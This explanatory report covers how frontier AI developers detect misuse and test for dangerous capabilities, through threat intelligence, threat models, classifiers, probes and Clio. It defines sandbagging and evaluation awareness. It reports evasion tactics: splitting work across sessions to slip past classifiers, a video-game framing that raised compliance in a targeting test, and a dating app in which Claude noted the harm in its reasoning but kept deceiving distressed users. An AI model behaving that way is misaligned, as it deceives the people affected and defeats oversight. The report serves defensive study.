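# How frontier AI developers gather and analyse evidence about misuse and dangerous model capabilities

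## What evidence does a developer need, and who collects it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Most people use these models to write code, letters and homework, but some want help with fraud, hacking, propaganda or weapons. To limit the harm, a developer needs to know who is misusing the model, and what the model could do if somebody misused it or left it to act on its own.

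Answering the first question requires threat intelligence, which is evidence about threat actors that a team collects and analyses so that somebody can act on it. A threat actor is a person, group or state body that tries to cause harm, here by using an AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operators, very likely based in Cambodia, who used ChatGPT to run a fake dating agency that took money from young men in Indonesia. One or two of them had asked for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer", which made the investigators' work easier. OpenAI banned the operators' accounts. This was misuse, which means using a model for a harmful purpose that the developer's rules forbid. What counts as misuse therefore changes when a developer rewrites its rules. Anthropic's newest usage policy, for example, took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Tom's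 Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*.

To answer the second question, developers run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do tasks that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a simulated company network. They also use red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find what a model or its protections let through. A red-teamer might rephrase a forbidden request forty ways until one version gets an answer. Both methods depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. A model that fails a hacking task in one try with no tools may pass it when given a command line and fifty tries.

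### Why one answer cannot replace the other

A test shows what a model can do under the test's conditions. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) summarises a test from Microsoft's annual security report in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over an entire simulated company network, including the main server and every user account, through a chain of 32 steps. The network had no defenders. The result is good evidence that the models can carry out a long attack, but it doesn't show whether any criminal has tried this, could get access to those models, or would get past an attentive security team.

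Evidence from observed misuse has a different limit, because it covers only what somebody attempted and the developer caught. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, all but one of the cases involve only Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception involves the more powerful Fable or Mythos class and concerns illicit distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. Anthropic points to the safeguards on its strongest models as an explanation. Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse: trained refusals, account checks, monitoring, bans, and classifiers, which are automated detectors that label or block prompts and outputs of a given kind (a request for a nerve agent recipe, say). Anthropic may well be right that they worked, but the record would look the same if few threat actors had got access to those models,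 or if some had misused them without being noticed. Readers also can't infer how common misuse is from the number of published cases, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found.

One of OpenAI's cases shows how much the two kinds of evidence can miss. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused, which a test of refusals would score as a success. But the same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. Whether the refusal mattered depends on uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. A novice who can write working ransomware only with a model's help gains a great deal from it, whereas an office with hundreds of staff and locally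 run Chinese models, such as this user described, could carry on without ChatGPT.

Other gaps will recur often enough to need names:

- **Zero data retention** is a service arrangement under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. A hospital may want it to protect patients' records, and an investigator who comes later finds nothing to read.
- A **reseller network** passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, often against the developer's rules. Thousands of strangers can then look like a few dozen users.
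- **Dual use** is the property of knowledge or work that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A method for growing a virus is useful to a vaccine laboratory and to a weapons programme.
- **Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it faces a test, for instance when it remarks that a company's emails look invented.
- **Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance on a test, as when a model gives wrong answers to questions it can answer.
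- The **chain of thought** is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. Testers read it for signs of sandbagging, such as a stated plan to score low.

### The intelligence cycle and Anthropic's six steps

Intelligence services have long described their work as a cycle. In the first stage, direction, the people who will use the intelligence say what they need to know. Collection is gathering the raw material, and processing is making it usable by translating, sorting and removing duplicates. Analysis is judging what the material means and how sure anyone can be. Dissemination is getting the result to people who can act on it, and their feedback about what helped and what was missing sets the next round of questions.

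At an AI company, a round of evidence gathering might start when the head of safeguards asks whether fraud gangs have begun to automate their chats with victims. Investigators pull the conversations of suspect accounts, translate them, and group the accounts that share a script. They conclude in a memo that two gangs have automated their chats and a third probably has. The engineers who receive the memo reply that they need fifty more examples before they can train a classifier, so the investigators go back to collect them.

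Anthropic describes its own process in six steps on its Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page. They fit the cycle only roughly.

| Stage of the cycle | Anthropic's step | What Anthropic does |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | none | |
| Collection | Detect | Finds concerning activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources |
| Processing and analysis | Investigate | Reviews the activity to understand what the actor was doing and by what methods |
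| Analysis | Attribute | Works out who is behind the activity, where the evidence allows |
| none | Disrupt | Bans the accounts involved |
| Feedback | Strengthen | Turns findings into better classifiers, policies and product safeguards |
| Dissemination | Share | Tells governments, partners and the public, when relevant |

The classical intelligence cycle does not include disruption because an intelligence agency usually reports to somebody else, who decides whether to act. A developer runs the service that the threat actor depends on, so it can cut off the actor directly. But the developer then loses a source of evidence, because a banned account produces no more conversations to study.

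Anthropic's list doesn't include direction and starts with activity that somebody has already noticed. A developer still needs threat models to decide what counts as concerning. A threat model is an account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. One might describe a small criminal group that wants to extort hospitals and can already send convincing phishing emails, but lacks the skill to move through a network once inside.

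In the espionage case that Anthropic labels GTG-20006, investigators used these steps to find that the actor had set up AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware, and to rebuild the malware until the products could not. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal label for actors it sees abusing AI.) The investigators also identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

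The next step was attribution, which means judging who is behind an activity and stating with what confidence. Anthropic described its attribution as "consistent with" public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, but did not claim proof. Anthropic disrupted the activity, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, and published indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as a domain or network address, that others can use to recognise the same actor. In a separate case in the same report, a French-speaking criminal had registered a domain that imitated the French national police. Another company's security team can search its own logs for such a domain.

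### Which teams do the work

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse and works with the wider Safeguards team to improve the company's defences. OpenAI has an "intelligence and investigations team", according to a Scripps News report that quotes its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo. These investigators use AI as a "force multiplier" for their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which presents ten cases from the three months since the company's previous report.

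Google and Microsoft were large security companies before they sold chatbots, so they also see attacks from the victim's side. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) explains that the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) draws on three sources: the tracking of threat actors, the defences on Google's platforms, and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which victims call in after a break-in. In one Mandiant case, an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. A developer with only its own chat logs could not have learned of this campaign unless the attacker had used its model.

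Investigators at Microsoft and Anthropic saw different parts of the same Russian operation. In July 2026, Microsoft Threat Intelligence described how someone was using hotel guest Wi-Fi to deliver malware. In September, Anthropic reported that GTG-20006, an actor it had watched build and run its tools with Claude, had used this method. OpenAI had argued in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that what an AI company learns about threat actors is most useful when it reaches hosting firms, software developers and social media platforms, which see other parts of the same operation.

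Other staff do most of the testing. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to evaluate its models for severe risks, Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, and Microsoft has had an AI Red Team since 2018. Security teams work to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numerical values a thief would need to run a copy without safeguards.

### Public misuse reports, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI first reported publicly on misuse in February 2024, in an account of state-affiliated threat actors. That spring, its second report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, described five propaganda campaigns and scored them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence operation spreads. None scored above 2, the score for operations that are active on several platforms but have not spread into genuine communities. By October 2025 the company had disrupted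 and reported more than 40 networks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

Google and Anthropic were publishing their own reports by early 2025. Anthropic published its first in March and others in August and November. The November report described a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic's reporting covered seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation.

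OpenAI began issuing shorter reports, each on one or two operations. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a fake expert institute with a website of copied academic work. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. In October, the company rated a Russian operation at 5 on the six-point scale, its highest rating so far, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

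The step from 2 to 5 is weak evidence of a trend in what AI does for propagandists, because the scale measures the reach of a whole operation. OpenAI found in February 2026 that AI-generated posts from the same batch could draw tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on how popular the posting account was.

Google's reports changed faster. On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) had "not yet observed" threat actors using fully autonomous attack pipelines against real targets. Ten weeks later, a new edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". It describes a tool that found and exploited software flaws with no human in the loop, and that Google linked to activity against French websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often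 without human help*. The September statement covered only what one company had seen, and Help Net Security dates the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack to early July, two months earlier.

### Safety policies and the decision to release

Misuse reports describe models already in use. To decide whether a new model is safe to release, developers rely on safety policies, which set out how a company will test for severe risks and respond to the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published policies by that December. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety policy.

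Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the policy requires stronger protections. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for biological and chemical weapons:

- A model reaches **High** if it gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
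- It reaches **Critical** if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new one without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

OpenAI commits not to deploy a model it rates High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

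Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, traces the main paths by which a model could lead to a disaster, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk by qualitative judgement, while xAI and the coding company Magic rely on benchmark scores. A score is easier to check than a judgement, but it is also easier to get wrong if the benchmark's questions have little to do with what a real attacker finds hard.

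Under most of these policies, staff compare evaluation results with the threshold to determine which protections the model needs before release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities during evaluation. Without that commitment, a model can score below a threshold because the testers did not try hard enough.

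Investigators' findings inform the same decision less formally. They can improve the safeguards carried over to a new model and show that a threat model was wrong about who attacks or how. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, after individuals with AI tools had run campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Developers may need to revise a threshold written for a well-funded team of experts once one person can do the same work.

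## How does a developer decide which threats to look for?

A general-purpose model could contribute to far more harms than a developer has the staff to test and watch for. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggest five ways to find harms to consider: ask experts in different fields, study past misuse of similar technology, go through published lists of risks, note what worries policymakers, and search high-risk systems for weak points. They accept that any later assessment can cover only the harms somebody thought of. A company won't test for a harm that nobody there has imagined, and its test results will look just as reassuring without that test.

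Developers then shorten the list. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets five criteria for a "tracked category", a kind of harm that gets its own tests and thresholds. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and evaluations must be able to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be net new, meaning the same actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost with older tools. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

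In practice, a developer has a short list of catastrophes to test for before release and a longer list of forbidden uses to watch for afterwards. The Cambodian dating scam would never qualify for the first list, but OpenAI's investigators pursued it because the company's rules forbid fraud. Measurability is the most questionable of the five criteria, since a harm is no less likely when nobody knows how to test for it.

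### Building a threat model

Once a harm is on the list, staff work out how somebody might cause it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published guidance on doing this for cyberattacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The guidance advises starting from the worst outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, and using past disasters and workshops with security specialists to write detailed scenarios.

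Each scenario needs an actor with an aim and a stated level of skill, money and patience. The hospital extortion gang from the previous section, for example, is weakest at moving through a network. Its aim matters as much as its skill, because a gang that wants a ransom will give up on a well-defended hospital and try the next one, while a spy service that wants one ministry's files will keep trying.

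Staff then list, in order, the steps the actor must take, a sequence security specialists call a kill chain. The arms company Lockheed Martin developed the best-known version, which has seven stages, from scouting the target to acting inside its network.

The developer then looks for the bottleneck, the step where most attempts fail, and asks whether the model makes that step easier. The gang attacking the hospital already writes good emails, so a model that writes better ones would help it only a little. The model would help far more if it could guide the gang from one infected laptop to the hospital's backup server.

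Testers and investigators can use that answer to decide what to do. Testers can put the model in a simulated network and see whether it can reach the backups. Engineers can train a classifier to flag requests for help with that step, and investigators can search for accounts that keep asking about it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends linking threats to tests in this way, but its example of a test, SWE-bench Verified, measures whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software. A model could do that very well and still be unable to navigate a hospital's network.

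### Why the hardest step matters most

Staff look for the bottleneck because help with the hardest step can raise a plan's overall chance of success the most. Suppose a plan has four steps, which succeed with chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying these gives 0.01, so 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. If a model raises the chance at the second step, the hardest, from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall chance triples. If it raises the first step from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall chance grows by only a fifth. Making the first step certain would only double the overall chance, while making the second certain would multiply it by ten.

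| What changes | Chance per attempt | Attempts a year | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |
| First step rises to 0.6 | 0.012 | 20 | 0.24 |
| Hardest step rises to 0.3 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Every step rises by a fifth | about 0.021 | 20 | about 0.41 |
| Hardest step rises to 0.3 and more people try | 0.03 | 60 | 1.8 |

An expected 0.6 successes a year means about three successes every five years. The chance of at least one success in a given year is about 46%, up from 18% without the model. The fourth row shows that a model that helps a little at every step can double the total, so looking only at the bottleneck can miss a large increase.

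This arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next, which is often untrue. If the first and third steps need the same skill, so that everyone who passes one also passes the other, the third step stops nobody new and the original total is 0.02, twice the first answer. A model that supplied the missing skill would then make both steps easier. Retries also break the assumption. An attacker who can try the hardest step ten times without anyone noticing gets through about 65% of the time, which raises the total to 0.065.

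The first four rows also assume a fixed number of attempts. If the model reduces the resources an attempt requires, more people may try, as in the last row, where expected successes rise ninefold. The newcomers might be less capable than those who tried before, which would lower the average chance of success. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh a model that helps many novices a little against one that helps a single actor carry out a huge attack.

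Estimates of the real chances are mostly guesses, because few people have attempted the worst harms and fewer have left records. The method is more useful for choosing which step to test than for forecasting how many attacks will succeed.

### How developers describe the attacker

All of these numbers depend on who is trying. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026. The descriptions vary a lot:

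| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts; terrorists | Actors working alone; professional hackers |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree; expert-backed teams with moderate resources | No description |
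| Magic | Experts and non-experts | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Nvidia | No description | No description |

Magic's description is the easiest to turn into a test because it specifies the skill, time and budget. A term like "well-resourced" is harder to test because it could mean a rich gang or the Russian state.

Google DeepMind traces the paths that could lead to a disaster, and it also uses its description of who might cause one to decide how closely to guard a model's weights. It reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction are probably less skilled at theft than a cybercrime syndicate. If so, they are more likely to misuse the public service than to steal the model, and the money is better spent on safeguards for that service.

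OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks emphasise the target and the degree of automation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's compilation of thresholds, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. With this approach, testers do not have to guess who the attacker is, but it is harder to say how much money and time they should spend.

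The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' policies concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for how the most skilled groups might use a model, even though those groups may be able to do the most harm. The usual justification is that a model helps experts less. Experts do gain less in relative terms, but they can gain more in absolute terms. For example, an expert team with an 80% chance of completing each of four steps succeeds 41% of the time, and a model that raises the chance at each step to 90% raises overall success to 66%. That is 1.6 times the original rate, compared with 3 times for the novices in the earlier example, but it adds about 25 successes per 100 attempts, compared with 2 for the novices.

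Zhang proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes, each with four or five tiers. He wrote mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. These developers can't ban a user or recall a model, so they have to think about attackers before release. Companies such as DeepSeek and Minimax have published little about the attackers they have in mind.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it should settle in a test |
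|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an existing interface | Does with AI what the field thought impossible | How hard testers work to draw out the model's abilities |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Which parts of the task testers fill in beforehand |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a few, sharing every job | An institution of 100 or more | Whether several people work over several sessions |
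| Operational infrastructure | What anyone can buy or download | Large, permanent facilities | Which tools and equipment to provide |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The budget for the test |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | How long the test runs |

Zhang profiles two threat actors whose differences would be hidden if a policy called both "moderately capable". The first is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for months with a shared university laboratory and almost no money. This person already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help an expert plan, rather than whether it can answer textbook questions. The second is a five-person criminal gang that has more money and skill with AI but knows little about its targets, so he would test whether the model speeds up the gang's research.

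The tiers also affect how to score a test. A model that completes a task in 10% of tries will succeed at least once in five tries 41% of the time, and almost always in a hundred. Zhang asks which figure matches the attacker a developer has in mind, but most policies are too vague for anyone to tell.

Some of the tiers are based on real data. Nearly all of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost $50,000 or less, while the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. The evidence on time is weaker. For terrorism Zhang uses how long planning took, and for cyberattacks he uses how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone detected them, which he admits is a different phase of the operation.

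The tiers are also hard to apply, even for their author. He defines the second tier of technical sophistication as running and controlling one's own model, yet he assigns it to the graduate, who has barely used AI beyond consumer chat interfaces. He puts the gang in the tier for people who own their infrastructure, although it rents. If two companies made such choices differently, their profiles would only appear comparable. None of the six attributes covers what the attacker wants, so a gang after ransom and a cult that hopes to kill thousands could get identical profiles.

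### Who checks the threat model?

Critics object that when an internal group approves the threat models, as at OpenAI, a company with a product to sell decides which dangers to look for. If the company assumes an unskilled attacker, its tests will be easy to pass.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 16% for identifying risks, which includes modelling how they lead to harm. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and independent oversight was largely absent.

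The low scores may understate what companies do, because they cover only what companies have put in writing. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores.

Expertise is another argument for keeping the work in-house. Goldstein and Sastry (Sastry worked at OpenAI) think employees may be among the most effective testers because they know the systems best. But they also warn that employees may think alike, lack knowledge of particular threats, or have an incentive to play down risks and avoid testing for new ones.

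Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a threat model, since a detailed one for a biological weapon is partly a set of instructions. But it justifies withholding only the steps, not the description of the attacker. A terrorist would learn nothing useful from Magic's sentence about an undergraduate with $1 million. Zhang proposes that companies publish such profiles in their safety policies and that outside auditors check whether each model's tests match them. Recording the profiles in a public registry before the results are known would stop a company from redefining its attacker after a bad score. An auditor could still approve a test that matched the wrong attacker, and catching that mistake requires evidence about real attackers.

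### How observed misuse changes a threat model

Investigators can supply some of that evidence. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to update their threat models with threat intelligence and incident reports. Anthropic's work on conventional weapons is one example.

A developer can learn which threats to look for from the misuse it finds. Most research on severe misuse had concentrated on cyberattacks and biology when Anthropic's investigators found groups using Claude to write software for rockets, drones and other weapons, which the company described as a new category of misuse. Many safety policies focus on novices, but these groups already had weapons hardware and knew how to use it. Claude did work that would otherwise have needed more software engineers. The groups also split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose, so a classifier that reads one request at a time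 could miss it.

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team concentrated its tests on drones because investigators had found threat actors working on them. The team already had some experience from *Project Pilot*, which had tested whether models could fly a drone to find and follow a target. The team also tested intelligence targeting, which means working out who somebody is and where they are.

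| Task | Best result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Link accounts that belong to the same person, in two invented protest movements | Mythos Preview did best, taking about 11 minutes for 37,000 words | A model wrote the posts, and they read unnaturally |
| Locate a photograph without any tools | Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km | No human attempted the same photographs |
| Find a person's home from a week of tweets | Mythos Preview's median error was 20.1 km | Tested models reliably placed only 8% of users within 1 km |
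| Write software that steers a drone into a vehicle | Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80% of launches | Opus 5 managed 20% across all nine settings |
| Write software that drops a payload from a drone | Opus 5 and Mythos 5 hit a fixed target almost every time | With a weaving target and gusting wind, Opus 5 managed 28% and the others far less |
| Write software that flies without reliable GPS | Opus 5 finished within 5 metres in about a third of flights when the signal dropped out | No model succeeded in the hardest setting |

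Targeting someone takes a lot of an analyst's time, which is much of what protects people from it. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read the 37,000 words. For the photographs, Anthropic used a comparison from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a street scene. The best players' median error was 151 km, although they saw different pictures and could look around.

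The tweets dated from 2010, so a model might have memorised them. Anthropic checked by giving the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users. None did better than always guessing New York City, which suggests that the models were drawing on what people wrote. Of the 135 users whom at least one model placed within a kilometre, 95 had mentioned something like a street or a university hall. Another 17 had revealed their location through clues such as dialect or local sports teams, and Anthropic attributed the other 23 mostly to luck.

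In the weapons tests, a model wrote flight software for a simulated drone, received the kind of data an engineer would get from a test flight, and revised its code over 12 or 15 flights. The conditions changed slightly each time so that it couldn't memorise the answer. Anthropic reports the results as a lower bound, because a real group would also have internet access and human engineers. The investigators had found such groups, whose members had expertise and used Claude as extra staff, so tests of a model working alone don't represent them well. Testing skilled engineers with and without the model would be more realistic and would measure uplift, which these tests do not. A real weapon also needs materials, manufacturing and hardware trials. In the four-step example, the results are evidence that one step has become easier, but they don't show how much easier.

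Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, hit the vehicle in 1.6% of launches but came close to the leading models on some of the easier tasks. A user whom Anthropic bans could therefore switch to a weaker model that nobody monitors.

Anthropic also introduced classifiers to detect requests about weapons development and high-yield explosives. It expects them to make mistakes, since much of the engineering is dual use.

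A test from November 2026 suggests that the revised threat model still had a gap. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that the evaluation firm Vals AI showed leading models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests. Sonnet 5.5 complied in 36%, but this rose to 82% when the researchers said the exercise was a video game. The researchers did not encounter a classifier from any company that blocked a response.

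Anthropic's rules of 8 October forbid using Claude to build targeting software. The Vals AI researchers asked the model to pick the targets itself and built no software. A classifier trained on weapons engineering may mistake such a request for ordinary image labelling. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards and widening its testing.

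## What can a developer see of the misuse of its models?

Every request to a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT reaches systems run by the developer or a cloud partner, so a developer could in principle examine all of them. But by 2024 people were already sending millions of messages a day, too many for anyone to read, and some of the best evidence isn't in the messages. So investigators combine automated detectors, account records, summaries that each cover many conversations, and information from outside the company.

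### Detectors that check each exchange

Classifiers first score each exchange. A high score may block the answer, while a middling one may only queue the exchange for review. Even a blocked request can be useful evidence. In May 2026 a classifier stopped Claude from helping with a grant application about a virus, and the investigation that followed uncovered a platform that gave dozens of biologists covert access to Anthropic's models.

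Classifiers' mistakes cluster around certain subjects. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) compared the verdicts of Anthropic's classifiers with a Claude model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their monsters' combat statistics. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated the Claude model's ratings as correct, so some of these apparent errors may have been that model's.

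Other detectors use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Engineers run the model on harmful and harmless examples, record the activations, and train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. A probe may also detect a dangerous subject that a user has disguised with code words. But it detects only what resembles its training examples, and it can't detect the user's intentions. If somebody asks for an ordinary login page and later uses it to steal passwords, the text and activations may contain nothing harmful.

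### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. Suppose a model's users have 100 million conversations in a month, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce 95 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If a second check, perhaps by a larger model that reads the whole conversation, keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alerts and 1,000 false ones remain.

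| Stage | Malicious | Innocent | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| Kept by the second check | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |

At five minutes per conversation, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to review everything the detector flagged. The second check cuts this to a little over two weeks but misses nine more malicious conversations. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If monster statistics mislead both, far more than 1% of the false alerts will pass the second check.

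Investigators can do better by judging accounts. Suppose that each account has 20 conversations, that the 100 malicious ones come from five accounts, and that investigators examine an account only after three alerts. All five malicious accounts will almost certainly reach three. If false alerts occur at random, an innocent account has about one chance in 900,000 of reaching three, so about six of the five million accounts will. Nearly half of the 11 accounts that investigators examine would then be malicious.

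False alerts are concentrated among certain users, though. If one user in 10,000 has a job or hobby that sets off the detector in a fifth of their conversations, about 400 of those 500 people will reach three alerts. The five malicious accounts are then among roughly 400 innocent ones. That is still a much better ratio than 1 in 1,050, and an investigator who opens the account of a Dungeons & Dragons player will quickly see that the alerts were false.

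### A fraud that no single message revealed

Even a perfect detector of harmful messages could have missed the dating-app network that Anthropic labels GTG-15001. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages from people who didn't exist. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for more messages and matches.

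The studio's standing instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, whose users know that the character is artificial. They barred the personas from ever admitting to being automated, but a role-play app might have the same rule to keep a story going. A flirtatious message reads the same in either setting, and neither the false advertising nor the charges appeared in any exchange. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its chain of thought but stayed in character.

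The deception was much clearer from the operation as a whole. The studio had recruited real people and mixed them into the feed, about one for every three personas, so that somebody could appear on a video call if a user became suspicious. Its developer documentation described a screen controller that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which relay other people's traffic to hide its origin. AI developers often find such accounts without reading any messages.

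### What account records add

A developer knows which email address opened an account, how the customer pays, and which network addresses the requests come from. These records can expose an operation whose prompts look harmless. Anthropic once found an account that had a randomly generated email address and used the same proxies as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. When Anthropic sees signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as Russia, it can demand proof of identity and ban users who don't provide it.

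Account records alone are weak evidence of harm. People have many legitimate reasons to use VPNs, which hide a user's location, and someone who gives a false name may still be using the model for something harmless, such as homework. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic tied to a Russian group writing software for attack drones, eight had done only ordinary freelance work. Judging each account separately would have cleared those eight, so investigators also have to work out which accounts belong together.

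### Finding patterns nobody was looking for

Detectors and account checks work best when a developer knows what it is looking for. Anthropic built Clio, which it described in December 2024, to find unexpected uses as well.

Clio uses a Claude model to summarise each conversation in a sample, for instance by stating what the user wanted. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for summaries that have similar meanings, and a standard algorithm sorts them into clusters. Claude then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters under broader headings. An analyst can browse from "writing" down to a narrow group such as formulaic articles for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it sorted 94% into the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations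 cost about $49, so at that price the 100 million in the earlier example would cost about $49,000.

This approach exposed misuse that looked innocent in any single conversation. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and further investigation showed that they were automated and coordinated. Another large cluster came from accounts that used an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic also ran Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because staff doubted that they had foreseen every way people could misuse that ability.

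Clio is poorly suited to finding a single attempt to build a weapon, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A classifier works better for a rare and severe harm that the developer has already thought of. Clio's summaries can also be wrong, and Anthropic's staff investigate a cluster before banning anyone in it.

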